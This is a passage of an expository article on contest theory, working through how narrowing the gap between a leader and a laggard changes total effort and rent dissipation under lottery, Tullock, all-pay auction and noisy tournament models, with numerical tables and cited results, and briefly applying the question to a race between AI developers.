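# Leveling contestant abilities and total effort in contests

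## Contests, ability gaps and what total effort measures

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends resources it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. Two firms that lobby a ministry for the same import licence are in a contest, because only one gets the licence and the other does not get its lobbyists' fees back. So are junior managers who work weekends in the hope of a single promotion, and two laboratories racing for a patent, where the loser has still paid for its staff and equipment. An ordinary auction is not a contest, because the losing bidders keep their money. In *An Introduction to Contests*, Beviá and Corchón (2024) add lawsuits, wars and sport to the examples. They point out that standard economic theory takes what people own at the outset as given, while contest theory is about how they acquire and keep it.

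Contestants are rarely equal. For example, one lobbyist may know the minister, or one laboratory may be two years ahead of another. The side with more ability or progress is the leader, and the other side is the laggard. Leveling up closes the gap by strengthening the laggard, as when the Australian government helps pay for the schooling of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students. Leveling down closes it by weakening the leader, as when racing officials make the favorite horse carry extra weight. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2022) surveys the research on such policies and gives both examples. Much of that research is about how leveling affects the contestants' total effort.

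### Where the theory came from

*The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 2008; first published in 1967) argues that studies of tariffs and monopolies had left out part of the harm. Economists normally deplore both, yet the studies kept finding that the harm was very small, and Mundell had warned in 1962 that somebody would soon conclude that economics had stopped mattering. The studies treated the money a tariff moves from consumers to a protected producer as no loss to society as a whole. But producers will pay to get the tariff, and other people will pay to stop it, and the studies did not count that spending. In theft, too, the stolen goods merely change hands, but the burglar's working hours and the householder's locks are resources that could have gone to something useful.

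Economists call the income from such a privilege a rent. Anne Krueger named the pursuit of rents "rent seeking" in 1974, as Charles Rowley recounts in his introduction to a volume of Tullock's selected works (Tullock 2005). The formula that most contest models still use came from a 1980 essay, Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*.

In labor economics, Lazear and Rosen (1979) asked in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. They answered that the president's salary is a prize. It need not match what the president produces, because its purpose is to give everyone lower down a reason to compete for it, over a whole career if necessary. They model the contest on a tennis match in which the organizers set the winner's and loser's prize money before play begins.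 Their model covers the skill that people acquire before the match and leaves out how hard they play, but later writers have used the same set-up for effort of every kind.

### Three rules for choosing a winner

A contest model needs a rule that determines the winner from the contestants' efforts. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, most of the literature uses one of three rules. To see how much they differ, suppose the leader supplies 30 units of effort and the laggard 10.

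In a lottery contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of all effort. The leader has supplied 30 of the 40 units, so it has a 75% chance of winning and the laggard has a 25% chance. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019) observe in *That's the ticket* that a raffle is the everyday version. Buying more tickets always improves the odds but never guarantees a win. The rule suits competitions in which effort and luck both matter a lot, and it is easy to calculate with.

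The lottery contest is the simplest of a family of rules that economists call Tullock contests. In the general version, the modeler raises each side's effort to some power before working out the shares. With a power of 2, the efforts of 30 and 10 count as 900 and 100, and the leader's chance rises to 90%. A higher power makes the contest more sensitive to differences in effort. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, note that one can also read each side's chance as its share of a divisible prize, as when two companies compete for parts of a city's building program.

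In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins for certain, and no one recovers the effort they spent. The leader's chance of winning is 100% with 30 units of effort against 10, and also with 11 against 10. Raising the power in a Tullock contest without limit leads to the same rule. The all-pay auction fits competitions in which the judge measures performance exactly and luck plays no part. The contestant with 10 units gets nothing in either case, though against a rival with 11, slightly more effort would have won.

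Lazear and Rosen's tournament with noise lies between these extremes. The highest output wins, and output is the sum of effort, ability or head start, and luck. Suppose luck adds between 0 and 40 units to each side's output, with every amount equally likely. If the sides are otherwise equal, the leader wins seven times in eight with 20 extra units of effort. If luck can add up to 200 units, it wins only about 60% of the time with the same extra effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that where luck matters more, extra investment raises the chance of winning by less, so a firm has to set the winning and losing prizes further apart to give people the same reason to invest.

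### Ways of being stronger

Under any of these rules, a contestant weighs its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, against the cost of its effort. A contestant can have an advantage in any of these three quantities.

The most obvious difference between contestants is unit cost, which is what one unit of effort costs a contestant. Lower unit cost means higher ability. For example, a laboratory with better engineers might spend $1 million on an experiment that costs its rival $2 million. A contestant may instead value the prize more, as a firm would if its factories could use the patented process at once. These two advantages have much the same effect on the contestant's own decision. A contestant that values the prize at 200 and pays 2 for each unit of effort faces the same choice as one that values the prize at 100 and pays 1, because every figure in its calculation is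 doubled.

A contestant's effort can also be more effective, meaning that each unit counts for more under the contest's rule. An hour's work by a lobbyist who knows the minister might count as much as two hours by anyone else. Finally, a contestant can have a head start, which is existing progress that counts toward winning without new effort.

A head start differs from an increase in ability, as the lottery contest shows. If the laggard exerts 10 units of effort and the leader 30, counting the laggard's effort double or giving it a head start of 10 units would each make the contest 20 against 30, so the laggard would have a 40% chance of winning. If the laggard then stopped trying, its chance would fall to zero in the first case, because there would be no effort to double. In the second, it would still have its 10-unit head start against the leader's 30 and would win a quarter of the time.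 Since a head start helps even a contestant that makes no effort, there is no reason to expect it to affect effort in the way that ability does.

### Effort, spending and the size of the prize

Chowdhury and colleagues call any outlay of resources "effort", which is common practice and does no harm so long as a unit of effort costs everyone the same. When unit costs differ, two quantities come apart. Total effort is the sum of the effort units that all contestants supply, for instance units of research done. Total spending is the sum of what the contestants pay for their effort. Take two laboratories:

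- The leader runs 200 experiments at $1 million each and pays $200 million.
- The laggard runs 100 experiments at $2 million each and pays $200 million.

Total effort is 300 experiments and total spending is $400 million. If the laggard learned to run its experiments for $1 million each, and neither side changed anything else, total effort would still be 300 experiments but total spending would drop to $300 million. In practice both laboratories would probably reconsider how much to do, and the models are meant to predict how. The phrase "the race has intensified" is ambiguous because it can mean more research or more spending, and a change in unit costs can change one without changing the other.

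Rent dissipation is total spending as a fraction of the value of the prize. If the patent is worth $900 million to whichever laboratory gets it and the two laboratories spend $400 million in total, they dissipate about 44% of its value. Tullock remarked in 1980 that most of the papers alongside his own took this fraction to be 100%, which is called full dissipation. He objected that this need not happen, because average cost and marginal cost can differ. A contestant stops spending when the next dollar no longer buys a dollar's worth of extra chance of winning, and by then its earlier dollars may have bought more than they cost, which leaves it with a surplus. Leininger, in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, states more strictly that with a finite number of players, full dissipation cannot occur in an equilibrium in which each player settles on one definite level of effort and none could gain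 by changing it.

### Whether more effort is welcome

Most of this literature assumes an organizer who wants more effort. Mealem and Nitzan call the contestants' total effort the organizer's revenue. They suggest that the assumption also fits courtship among animals, where several males compete for one female and their effort helps her judge which is fittest. Vojnović (2016), in *Introduction and Preview*, the opening chapter of a book on contest theory, states that the book aims to provide results that contest designers can use.

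Judging a contest by total effort makes sense for a sports league or a sales manager. Chowdhury and colleagues adopt this convention but note that it makes less sense elsewhere. Wars, for example, have no organizer. A recruiter wants to find the best candidate and may not mind how hard the others tried. In research and development, the winner's effort may matter more than the total. And they consider it highly questionable that society should want to maximize effort that goes into corruption or wastes resources.

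The tradition that descends from Tullock starts from that last point. *Rent Seeking*, a working paper on the social cost of contestable benefits, treats the resources that contestants spend competing for those benefits as a loss, because they produce nothing. An arms race can be worse than wasteful, since the effort produces weapons. A proof that total effort rises when the gap between two contestants narrows would therefore give the owner of a football league a reason to narrow it, and a diplomat trying to calm an arms race a reason not to. Research races are harder to classify because the effort yields inventions that people want, along with duplicated work and, for some technologies, danger.

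### The claim to be tested

The usual reason for expecting a narrower gap to bring more effort is the discouragement effect, the claim that a gap makes the laggard, and then the leader, try less hard. The laggard cuts back because a given effort brings it a smaller return than an evenly matched contestant would get. The leader then faces a weaker challenge, so it can also cut back and still expect to win. In a 1979 version of this argument by Lazear and Rosen, for any given difference between the winning and losing prizes, both players invest less when strong and weak players mix than when each kind plays only its own. When one player is much more skilled, luck seldom leaves the two outputs close together, so a little more investment by either player seldom changes who wins.

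Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) finds the same pattern in several kinds of contest that unfold over time, including races and knockout competitions, and uses it to explain why contestants' combined effort is often considerably less than the value of the prize. Chowdhury and colleagues call it debatable whether differences between contestants always reduce effort. If they did, closing any gap would make both sides work harder.

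Suppose a trailing AI developer steals technology from the leader and narrows the gap between them. Does the race intensify, and by more than it would if new rivals had entered?

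## Why closing a gap raises effort in a lottery contest

Suppose a leader and a laggard compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth V to each. The leader's unit cost of effort is c1, and the laggard's is c2, which is higher. Both sides know both costs, and they choose their efforts, x1 for the leader and x2 for the laggard, at the same time. These assumptions determine how hard each side tries, how often each wins and how much of the prize's value their combined efforts use up.

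### Solving the contest

The leader's payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost of its effort:

V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1

The laggard's payoff is the same expression with the 1s and 2s exchanged. A little more effort by the leader raises its expected winnings at a rate of V·x2/(x1 + x2)² per unit. This rate drops as the leader's effort grows, so the leader should keep adding effort until the rate has come down to its unit cost, and then stop. The same reasoning for the laggard gives a second equation. Economists call the pair the first-order conditions:

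V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1

V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

A pair of efforts that satisfies both is a pure equilibrium, "pure" because neither side chooses its effort at random.

Adding the two equations gives V/(x1 + x2) = c1 + c2, so total effort is V/(c1 + c2). Dividing the second by the first gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so if the laggard's unit cost is four times the leader's, the leader supplies four times as much effort. The leader's chance of winning is therefore c2/(c1 + c2), and the laggard's is c1/(c1 + c2).

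It also follows that c1·x1 = c2·x2, so the two sides spend the same amount of money, but the leader gets more effort for it. Another way to see this is to start from a contestant's chance of winning, p. Raising effort by 1% raises that chance by about p(1 − p) of a percentage point, which is 0.25 of a point at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.8, and almost nothing at p = 0.99. The contestant stops raising effort when another 1% would cost as much as it adds to expected winnings, which happens when its spending equals V·p(1 − p). The rival's chance is 1 − p, so the formula gives the same spending for the rival.

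Total spending is then 2V·p(1 − p). Writing k for the cost ratio c2/c1, rent dissipation is

2k/(1 + k)²

Two contestants in a lottery contest together spend half of what the prize is worth when they are level (k = 1) and less at any other ratio. They spend 48% at a ratio of 1.5, 44% at 2, 32% at 4 and 17% at 10.

Other papers reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) gives the formula for total effort when contestants differ in how much they value the prize. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) derives the pure equilibrium of the lottery contest for any number of contestants, who may differ in how they value the prize or in their ability to win it. The two-contestant formulas are a special case of this result.

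### From a cost ratio of four to a level contest

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 4. The leader exerts 0.16 units of effort and wins 80% of the time, while the laggard exerts 0.04, so total effort is 0.20. Each side spends 0.16, for a combined spending of 0.32.

Now the laggard's unit cost falls to 1, and nothing else changes. Each contestant supplies 0.25 units of effort at a cost of 1 per unit, so total effort and total spending are both 0.50. Closing the gap has multiplied total effort by 2.5 and raised total spending by 56%. The table keeps the leader's cost at 1 and shows other values of the laggard's cost, including one below 1, at which the former laggard is the stronger contestant.

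| Laggard's unit cost | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Total spending | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 33% |

Total effort and total spending rise at different rates. When the laggard's cost falls from 10 to 4, total spending nearly doubles. When it falls from 2 to 1, total spending rises by only an eighth, but total effort rises by half. So if "the race has intensified" means that the rivals are spending more, most of the increase comes while the laggard is still well behind, but the last part of the catching up matters a great deal if the phrase means that they are doing more research.

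Lowering the laggard's cost of effort raises total effort, V/(c1 + c2), in two ways. It makes the contest closer, and it lowers the average cost of effort, which would raise total effort even if the gap stayed the same. If both costs halved, total effort would double, but total spending would not change because it depends only on the ratio of the costs. The rise in spending from 0.32 to 0.50 is therefore the cleaner measure of the effect of the closer match alone. Finding how total effort changes when leveling leaves the average cost unchanged takes a separate calculation.

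The extra spending comes out of the contestants' surplus. In the unequal contest, the leader wins 0.80 on average and spends 0.16, which leaves it 0.64, while the laggard is left with 0.04. After leveling, each has 0.25. The leader loses 0.39 and the laggard gains 0.21, so their combined surplus falls by 0.18, which equals the increase in total spending.

### Why the leader tries harder

In the example, the laggard raises its effort because its cost per unit of effort has fallen to a quarter of what it was. The leader's effort also rises, from 0.16 to 0.25, even though its cost per unit has not changed.

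A contestant's best reply is the effort that maximizes its payoff given its rival's effort. Solving the leader's first-order condition for x1 gives the best reply √(V·x2/c1) − x2. When V and c1 both equal 1, the leader's best reply rises from 0.09 against a laggard effort of 0.01 to 0.16 against 0.04, 0.21 against 0.09 and a peak of 0.25 against 0.25. It then falls to 0.21 against 0.49 and to zero against 1.

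A leader facing a very weak rival is nearly sure to win, so more effort barely improves the leader's chance. As the rival gets stronger, that chance falls toward one half, where an extra 1% of effort changes the odds most, so the leader has more reason to work hard. Once the rival is ahead, each further gain in the rival's strength gives the former leader less reason to do so.

In the base example, the leader's effort is already high enough that any increase would lower the laggard's best reply. With a unit cost of 4, the laggard would match a leader who supplied 0.0625. Its best reply to the leader's actual effort of 0.16 is only 0.04, and it would stay out if the leader supplied 0.25. The leader, by contrast, would respond to more effort by the laggard by increasing its own.

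The best replies also show how much of the rise in total effort comes from each side. Suppose the laggard's cost falls to 1 while the leader's effort stays at 0.16. The laggard's best reply rises from 0.04 to 0.24, which raises total effort from 0.20 to 0.40. The leader then responds, the laggard adjusts slightly, and they end at 0.25 each. About two thirds of the increase comes from the laggard's response to its own lower cost, and nearly all the rest comes from the leader's response to a stronger rival.

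*Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* (Baik, 1994) shows this pattern for a wide class of contest rules that includes the lottery. The effect depends on the kind of advantage. As one player comes to want the prize more, that player always tries harder, while the opponent tries harder until the contest is even and less hard after that. Total effort rises until the contest is even, then may rise or fall. If the players instead differ in how much each unit of effort counts, individual and total effort are highest when the contest is even and fall as one player becomes stronger than the other.

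Baik's result on ability also applies to unit costs if we measure money spent instead of effort. A laboratory with a unit cost of 1 gets four times as much research per dollar as one with a unit cost of 4, so each dollar the leader spends counts four times as much in the contest. Measured in dollars, both sides have the same unit cost, and both spend less the further the ratio of their original unit costs moves from 1.

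"Even" here refers to the chances of winning, which can depend on more than ability. Baik points out that the weaker player can be more likely to win if it values the prize enough. In a lottery contest, a player whose effort counts half as much as the opponent's but who values the prize three times as highly will try three times as hard and win 60% of the time. Making that player more able would widen the gap in the odds, so both sides would try less.

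Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, calls the player who values the prize more the "favorite" and the other the "underdog." Nti found that if the underdog's valuation rises, both players try harder, but if the favorite's rises, the favorite tries harder and the underdog tries less. The same asymmetry holds for costs. In the base example, if the leader's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 while the laggard's stays at 4, the leader's effort rises from 0.16 to about 0.20 and the laggard's falls from 0.04 to about 0.025. Total effort rises slightly because the leader's unit cost is lower, but total spending falls from 0.32 to 0.20.

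### How far this depends on the lottery rule

Chowdhury and colleagues credit Baik, Stein and several others with showing that inequality lowers total effort in contests of this kind when each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that this result is far from general. In the version where one player's effort counts for more, the two players always choose equal efforts, and any gap lowers both. They call this a knife-edge case. Among the frequently used models, they find that the usual discouragement account holds exactly only in this one and in a tournament that is essentially the same model in another form.

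Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, trace the pattern to the formula. Under every Tullock rule, whatever its parameters, extra effort by the player who is ahead makes additional effort by the player who is behind less effective, which they call suppression. The same algebra implies that extra effort by the trailing player makes the leader's additional effort more effective, which is why the leader responds when the trailing player gets stronger.

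Sorokin and Matros then build a rule that can work the other way, which they call empowerment, and apply it to patent races, among other cases. Where patents are strong, the leading firm's research gives it more exclusive control, and the trailing firm's research achieves less. Where patents are weak and knowledge leaks through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change employers, the leader's research can make the follower's more productive. In that case, under their rule, more effort by the follower would make the leader's effort less effective, so the leader would have a reason to ease off as the follower caught up. Their model is solved only for rivals with equal costs, or with costs drawn from the same distribution, so it does not show how closing a known gap would change total effort. But it does show that the leader's response in the lottery contest depends on an assumption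 about how the competition works, which may be wrong for research with heavy spillovers.

Real leaders also may not behave this way. Brox and Goller (2024) found in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* that stronger players in professional darts did not slacken as their advantage grew.

### When one side can commit first

So far the two sides have chosen their efforts at the same time. Often one of them can commit earlier, for instance by signing a contract for a large laboratory that it cannot cancel. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that a favorite who can do this will commit to more effort than in the simultaneous contest, because the underdog will respond by reducing its own. An underdog who can commit first will choose less effort than in the simultaneous contest, because more would provoke the favorite into trying harder.

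In the base example, a leader who commits first chooses an effort of 0.25, just enough to keep the laggard out. Total effort rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but total spending falls from 0.32 to 0.25 because the laggard spends nothing. When the gap is smaller, the leader does not shut the laggard out, and spending can rise. At a cost ratio of 1.5, the leader's commitment raises spending from 0.48 to 0.56. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, ran a laboratory contest in which favorites who moved first over-committed, as Dixit predicted.

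If the laggard commits first in the base example, it chooses only about 0.016, and the leader replies with about 0.11, for a total effort of 0.125. Both sides prefer this to any other order of moves. Compared with simultaneous choice, the laggard's payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and the leader's from 0.64 to 0.77. Baik studied contests in which the players first announce when they will act, and found that in a lopsided contest they expend less effort than they would if they chose simultaneously. In an even contest the option makes no difference, since neither side can gain by committing first.

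Closing a gap raises effort even more if the rivals can choose the order of moves that suits them both, because total effort in the unequal contest is then even lower than the simultaneous model implies. In the base example, leveling then quadruples total effort, from 0.125 to 0.50.

### When effort decides more of the outcome

The lottery contest is the Tullock contest with a power of 1. If the power is r instead, an increase of 1% in effort counts as roughly r% under the rule, so each side's spending becomes r·V·p(1 − p). The two sides still spend equal amounts, and the ratio of their efforts is still k, but the leader's chance is now k^r/(1 + k^r). Rent dissipation is

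2r·k^r/(1 + k^r)²

*Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) attributes the equivalent solution for contestants with different valuations to Nti.

With the same cost ratio of 4 and r = 0.5, the leader wins only two times in three, and closing the gap raises total spending from 0.22 to 0.25, or by an eighth. With r = 1, spending rises from 0.32 to 0.50, the 56% increase in the base example. With r = 1.15, it rises from 0.32 to 0.575, an increase of 78%. A higher r raises spending in a level contest because each side has more to gain from a small edge. In an unequal contest, it also makes the same cost advantage more decisive, which weakens both sides' reasons to try. Going from r = 1 to r = 1.15, these two effects almost cancel in the unequal contest, so spending there stays at about 0.32.

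An organizer who wants effort should therefore not always make the judging as precise as possible, because some luck in the outcome keeps the weaker contestant trying, which in turn keeps the stronger one working. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, interprets r as the accuracy with which the organizer identifies the better performance, and finds that the best level falls as the difference in ability grows. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for differences in valuation, and finds that the best r is always below 2. When one contestant's costs are four times the other's, the best r is about 1.1.

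The formulas stop applying when r is too high. The laggard's expected winnings are V·(1 − p), where p is the leader's chance of winning, and its effort costs r·V·p(1 − p). If r·p is greater than 1, the effort costs more than the laggard wins on average, so it would do better to exert none. Suppose r is 1.5 and the cost ratio is 4. Under the first-order conditions, the laggard would spend 0.148V for a one-in-nine chance worth 0.111V, so it would quit. But with no opponent, the leader could win with a trivial effort, and the laggard would then gain by competing again, so no pair of definite efforts is stable.

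Nti showed that a unique pure equilibrium exists exactly when r ≤ 1 + 1/k^r, where k is the cost ratio. For equal contestants the limit on r is 2, and as r approaches it they spend nearly the whole value of the prize. The limit falls to about 1.38 at a cost ratio of 2, 1.19 at 4 and 1.08 at 10. It never falls below 1, so the lottery contest always has a pure equilibrium, however unequal the contestants. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) proves bounds on r for two players with unequal costs who compete in several dimensions, and with a single dimension the bound is also 1.

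Within these limits, a wide gap holds spending down whatever the value of r. *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* (Baik, 2004), which covers the broader family of ratio-form rules, shows that both players spend the same fraction of what the prize is worth to them. This fraction is never larger than the laggard's chance of winning, because the laggard will not spend more than that chance is worth. If the laggard has one chance in ten, the two together spend at most a fifth of the prize.

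Above the limit, at least one side must choose its effort at random in equilibrium, so that the rival cannot prepare an exact reply. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994) proved in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that two equal contestants have such an equilibrium when r is greater than 2. For unequal contestants, there is an equilibrium equivalent to that of the all-pay auction when r is at least 2.

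## Closing a gap when the highest effort or output wins

In the lottery contest, a laggard with four times the leader's unit cost still wins one time in five, because any effort gives some chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who exerts less effort always loses, so a wide gap holds effort down more than it does in the lottery contest.

### The all-pay auction

Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 1 to each side and each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 4. No pair of fixed efforts is stable. If the leader supplied 0.10 units, the laggard could win by supplying slightly more, at a cost of just over 0.40. The leader would then top that, and the bidding would climb until the leader reached 0.25. Beating that would cost the laggard more than the prize is worth, so it would quit. The leader could then cut back, which would bring the laggard in again.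 In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses its effort at random, which economists call a mixed equilibrium.

A contestant will randomize only among efforts that pay equally well, and this condition determines the odds. The laggard never supplies more than 0.25, so the leader can always secure a payoff of 0.75 by supplying that much. Write F1(x) for the probability that the leader's effort is below x, and F2(x) for the same probability for the laggard. The equilibrium conditions, for any x between 0 and 0.25, are

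F1(x) − 4x = 0

F2(x) − x = 3/4

The first line is the laggard's payoff from an effort of x, which is its chance of beating the leader minus its cost. This payoff is zero at every effort up to 1/4, so the laggard is indifferent among them. The second line is the leader's payoff, which is 3/4 at every effort in the same range. Solving the first line gives F1(x) = 4x, so the leader is equally likely to choose any effort in the range. Solving the second gives F2(x) = 3/4 + x, so the laggard makes no effort three quarters of the time and otherwise chooses as the leader does.

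The leader's effort averages 1/8. The laggard competes only a quarter of the time, and its effort averages 1/8 when it does, so its overall average is 1/32. Expected total effort is 5/32, or about 0.16. Each side spends 1/8 on average, for a total of 1/4. The leader wins seven times in eight.

If the laggard's unit cost falls to 1, each side is willing to bid up to 1 and picks an effort at random between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Total effort and total spending both average 1, the full value of the prize, so neither side gains anything on average. In half of such contests, the two together spend more than the prize is worth.

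In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) present this equilibrium for contestants who value the prize differently, which is equivalent to having different unit costs. They credit it to earlier work by Hillman and Riley.

### Why the gap matters more than in a lottery contest

For any cost ratio k, the two contestants in an all-pay auction together spend 1/k of the prize on average. The table compares this with the lottery contest, again with a prize of 1 and a leader's unit cost of 1.

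| Laggard's unit cost | Total effort, lottery | Total effort, all-pay | Total spending, lottery | Total spending, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the laggard's cost falls from 4 to 1, total effort in the all-pay auction rises to 6.4 times its original level, and total spending quadruples. In the lottery contest, total effort rises to 2.5 times its original level, and total spending rises by 56%.

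The difference arises because a weak laggard caps both contestants' efforts in an all-pay auction. The leader never needs to exert more effort than the most the laggard would find worthwhile. Closing the gap raises that cap from 0.25 to 1, which quadruples the leader's average effort. The laggard's average effort rises sixteenfold, because the laggard also stops staying out of the contest. A lottery contest has no such cap, because no amount of effort guarantees the leader a win and a little effort is always worthwhile for the laggard.

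A small gap also reduces total spending much more in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. If the laggard's unit cost is 10% higher than the leader's, total spending falls from 100% of the prize to 91% in an all-pay auction, but only from 50% to 49.9% in a lottery contest. So if competition for a patent works like an all-pay auction, closing the last small gap raises spending substantially, whereas in a lottery contest most of the increase comes earlier, while the gap is still large.

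The two columns for each quantity cross at a cost ratio of about 2.4. Mealem and Nitzan report in *Contest effort* that Fang derived this threshold in 2002. Above it, the lottery contest produces more effort than the all-pay auction, because the all-pay auction is much more sensitive to the gap. Mealem and Nitzan also cite a stronger result from 2013, that whenever two contestants are unequal, some Tullock contest with a power below 2 draws more effort from them than the all-pay auction does. For instance, at a cost ratio of 1.5, the contestants spend about 70% of the prize in a Tullock contest with a power of 1.53, against 67% in the all-pay auction.

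In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) used the model to explain why few contenders actively compete for political favors and why they spend so little relative to what the favors are worth. In their account, contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out.

This explanation can also hold when luck plays a small part. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, notes that expected spending can then be exactly the same as in a contest without luck. This happens in Tullock contests with a power of 2 or more, and Che and Gale found other cases among contests where the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' spending.

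The result does require each side to know the other's strength. Kirkegaard gives each contestant a private valuation of the prize, so its rival knows only the range of possible values and their odds. If the two ranges start out identical and one then stretches upward by 1%, total spending rises by about 0.5%. If both valuations were public, the same change would lower total spending by about 0.5%. This reversal holds however slight the uncertainty, as long as the gap between the contestants is small enough.

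Closing a gap can still raise total spending. If a contestant who values the prize 1% less than the other comes to value it equally, total spending rises by about 1.5% when valuations are public and 0.5% when they are private. With private valuations, a very small gap has almost no effect of its own, and total spending follows the two contestants' average valuation.

### Tournaments with noise

Suppose the leader in a tournament with noise starts with a lead of d units and the two sides supply x1 and x2. The leader has the higher output, and so wins, unless luck favors the laggard by more than d + x1 − x2. Let g be the density of luck, meaning that g(z) measures how likely luck is to favor the laggard by almost exactly z units. Both sides have the same cost function, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Writing c′ for the cost of the next unit, the first-order conditions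 are

V·g(d + x1 − x2) = c′(x1)

V·g(d + x1 − x2) = c′(x2)

Each side thus works until its marginal cost equals the prize times the density of luck at the current gap. Lazear and Rosen derived this condition with the difference between the winner's and loser's pay in place of V. One more unit of effort changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been nearly tied, and a near tie is equally likely for both sides. The left-hand sides are therefore identical, so the leader and the laggard supply the same effort, however large the lead, and the gap stays at its original size, d.

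Closing the gap then raises effort if and only if g(0) is larger than g(d). The next three examples differ in how luck works. In each, the prize is worth 800, supplying x units costs x²/2 (so the next unit costs about x), and the leader is 20 units ahead.

In the first case, luck independently adds between 0 and 40 units to each side's output, with every amount equally likely. The difference between the two draws is most likely to be near zero, and its density falls linearly from 1/40 at zero to zero at 40 units either way. In the second case, the difference is equally likely to be anything from 40 units in the leader's favor to 40 in the laggard's, so the density is 1/80 throughout. In the third case, large differences are more likely than small ones, and the density rises linearly from zero at no difference to 1/40 at 40 units either way.

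| Density of luck | Leader's chance with a 20-unit lead | Total effort with the lead | Total effort when level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak at zero | 88% | 20 | 40 |
| Flat | 75% | 20 | 20 |
| Two peaks, at 40 either way | 63% | 20 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the density is 1/80 in all three cases, so each side supplies 10 units of effort. Closing the gap in the first case doubles total effort and quadruples total spending, from 100 to 400. In the second case, it changes who wins but not each side's effort. In the third, it leaves neither side with a reason to supply any effort.

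Something like the last case could happen if one of two laboratories is bound to make a large breakthrough and nobody knows which. If they start level, the breakthrough decides the contest and ordinary effort seldom matters. If one starts well ahead and the other makes the breakthrough, they end up nearly level, and effort may decide who wins.

Drugov and Ryvkin prove the general result that a wider gap lowers total effort when the density of the difference in the two sides' luck has a single peak at zero, and raises it when the density is U-shaped. They also note that the difference is single-peaked if each side's luck comes independently from the same single-peaked distribution. Whenever the two sides' luck is independent and follows the same distribution, even one with several peaks, the density of the difference is highest at zero, so removing a gap completely cannot lower effort. Removing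 it can lower effort only if the two sides' luck is linked, as when a breakthrough for one laboratory rules out the same breakthrough for the other, or follows different distributions.

These formulas also require enough luck. Lazear and Rosen observed that a pure equilibrium exists only if chance plays a large enough part. If luck added only 0 to 25 units to each side's output, two equal contestants following the first-order conditions would each supply 32 units at a cost of 512, for an even chance at a prize of 800, worth 400 on average. Each would do better to quit, so those efforts are not an equilibrium. Baye and colleagues note that the tournament turns into the all-pay auction as luck shrinks toward zero.

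### The logit rule

A convenient version of the tournament with noise is the logit rule, in which the leader's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z/s))

Here z is the leader's advantage in effort and head start combined, and s measures how much luck matters. At least one calibrated model of competition between AI developers uses this rule. Some economists, including Mealem and Nitzan, also call Tullock contests "logit", though those work differently.

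Under the logit rule, the odds of winning depend only on the difference between the contestants' efforts. If one side supplies 10 units and the other 30, adding 100 to each leaves the odds unchanged. In a lottery contest, the same addition would raise the weaker side's chance from 25% to 46%, because the ratio of their efforts would be much closer to one. A contestant that supplies no effort still has some chance of winning under the logit rule, unlike in a lottery contest.

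Moving ahead slightly raises a contestant's chance of winning by p(1 − p)/s per unit, which is worth V·p(1 − p)/s per unit. The density of luck at the current gap is also p(1 − p)/s, and it has a single peak at zero, so the gain from moving ahead is largest in an even contest. When the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the gain is 64% as large; at 90% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 4%. The gain is the same for both sides, so a laggard with a 10% chance gains as much from the next small unit of progress as a leader with a 90% chance.

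The product p(1 − p) also determined spending in the lottery contest, but there it measured the return to raising effort by 1%, not by one unit as it does here. Drugov and Ryvkin note that a tournament can be rewritten as a Tullock contest if each side's luck follows a Gumbel distribution. An advantage that adds to output then becomes one that multiplies effort.

If costs again equal x²/2 and luck is large enough for a pure equilibrium, closing a gap that gave the leader an 80% chance of winning raises each side's effort by 56%. Total spending rises by 144% because costs grow with the square of effort. In the lottery example, where the leader also had an 80% chance, spending rose by the same 56% as effort does here, since p(1 − p), where p is the leader's chance of winning, rises from 0.16 to 0.25 in both cases.

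### When skills are uncertain

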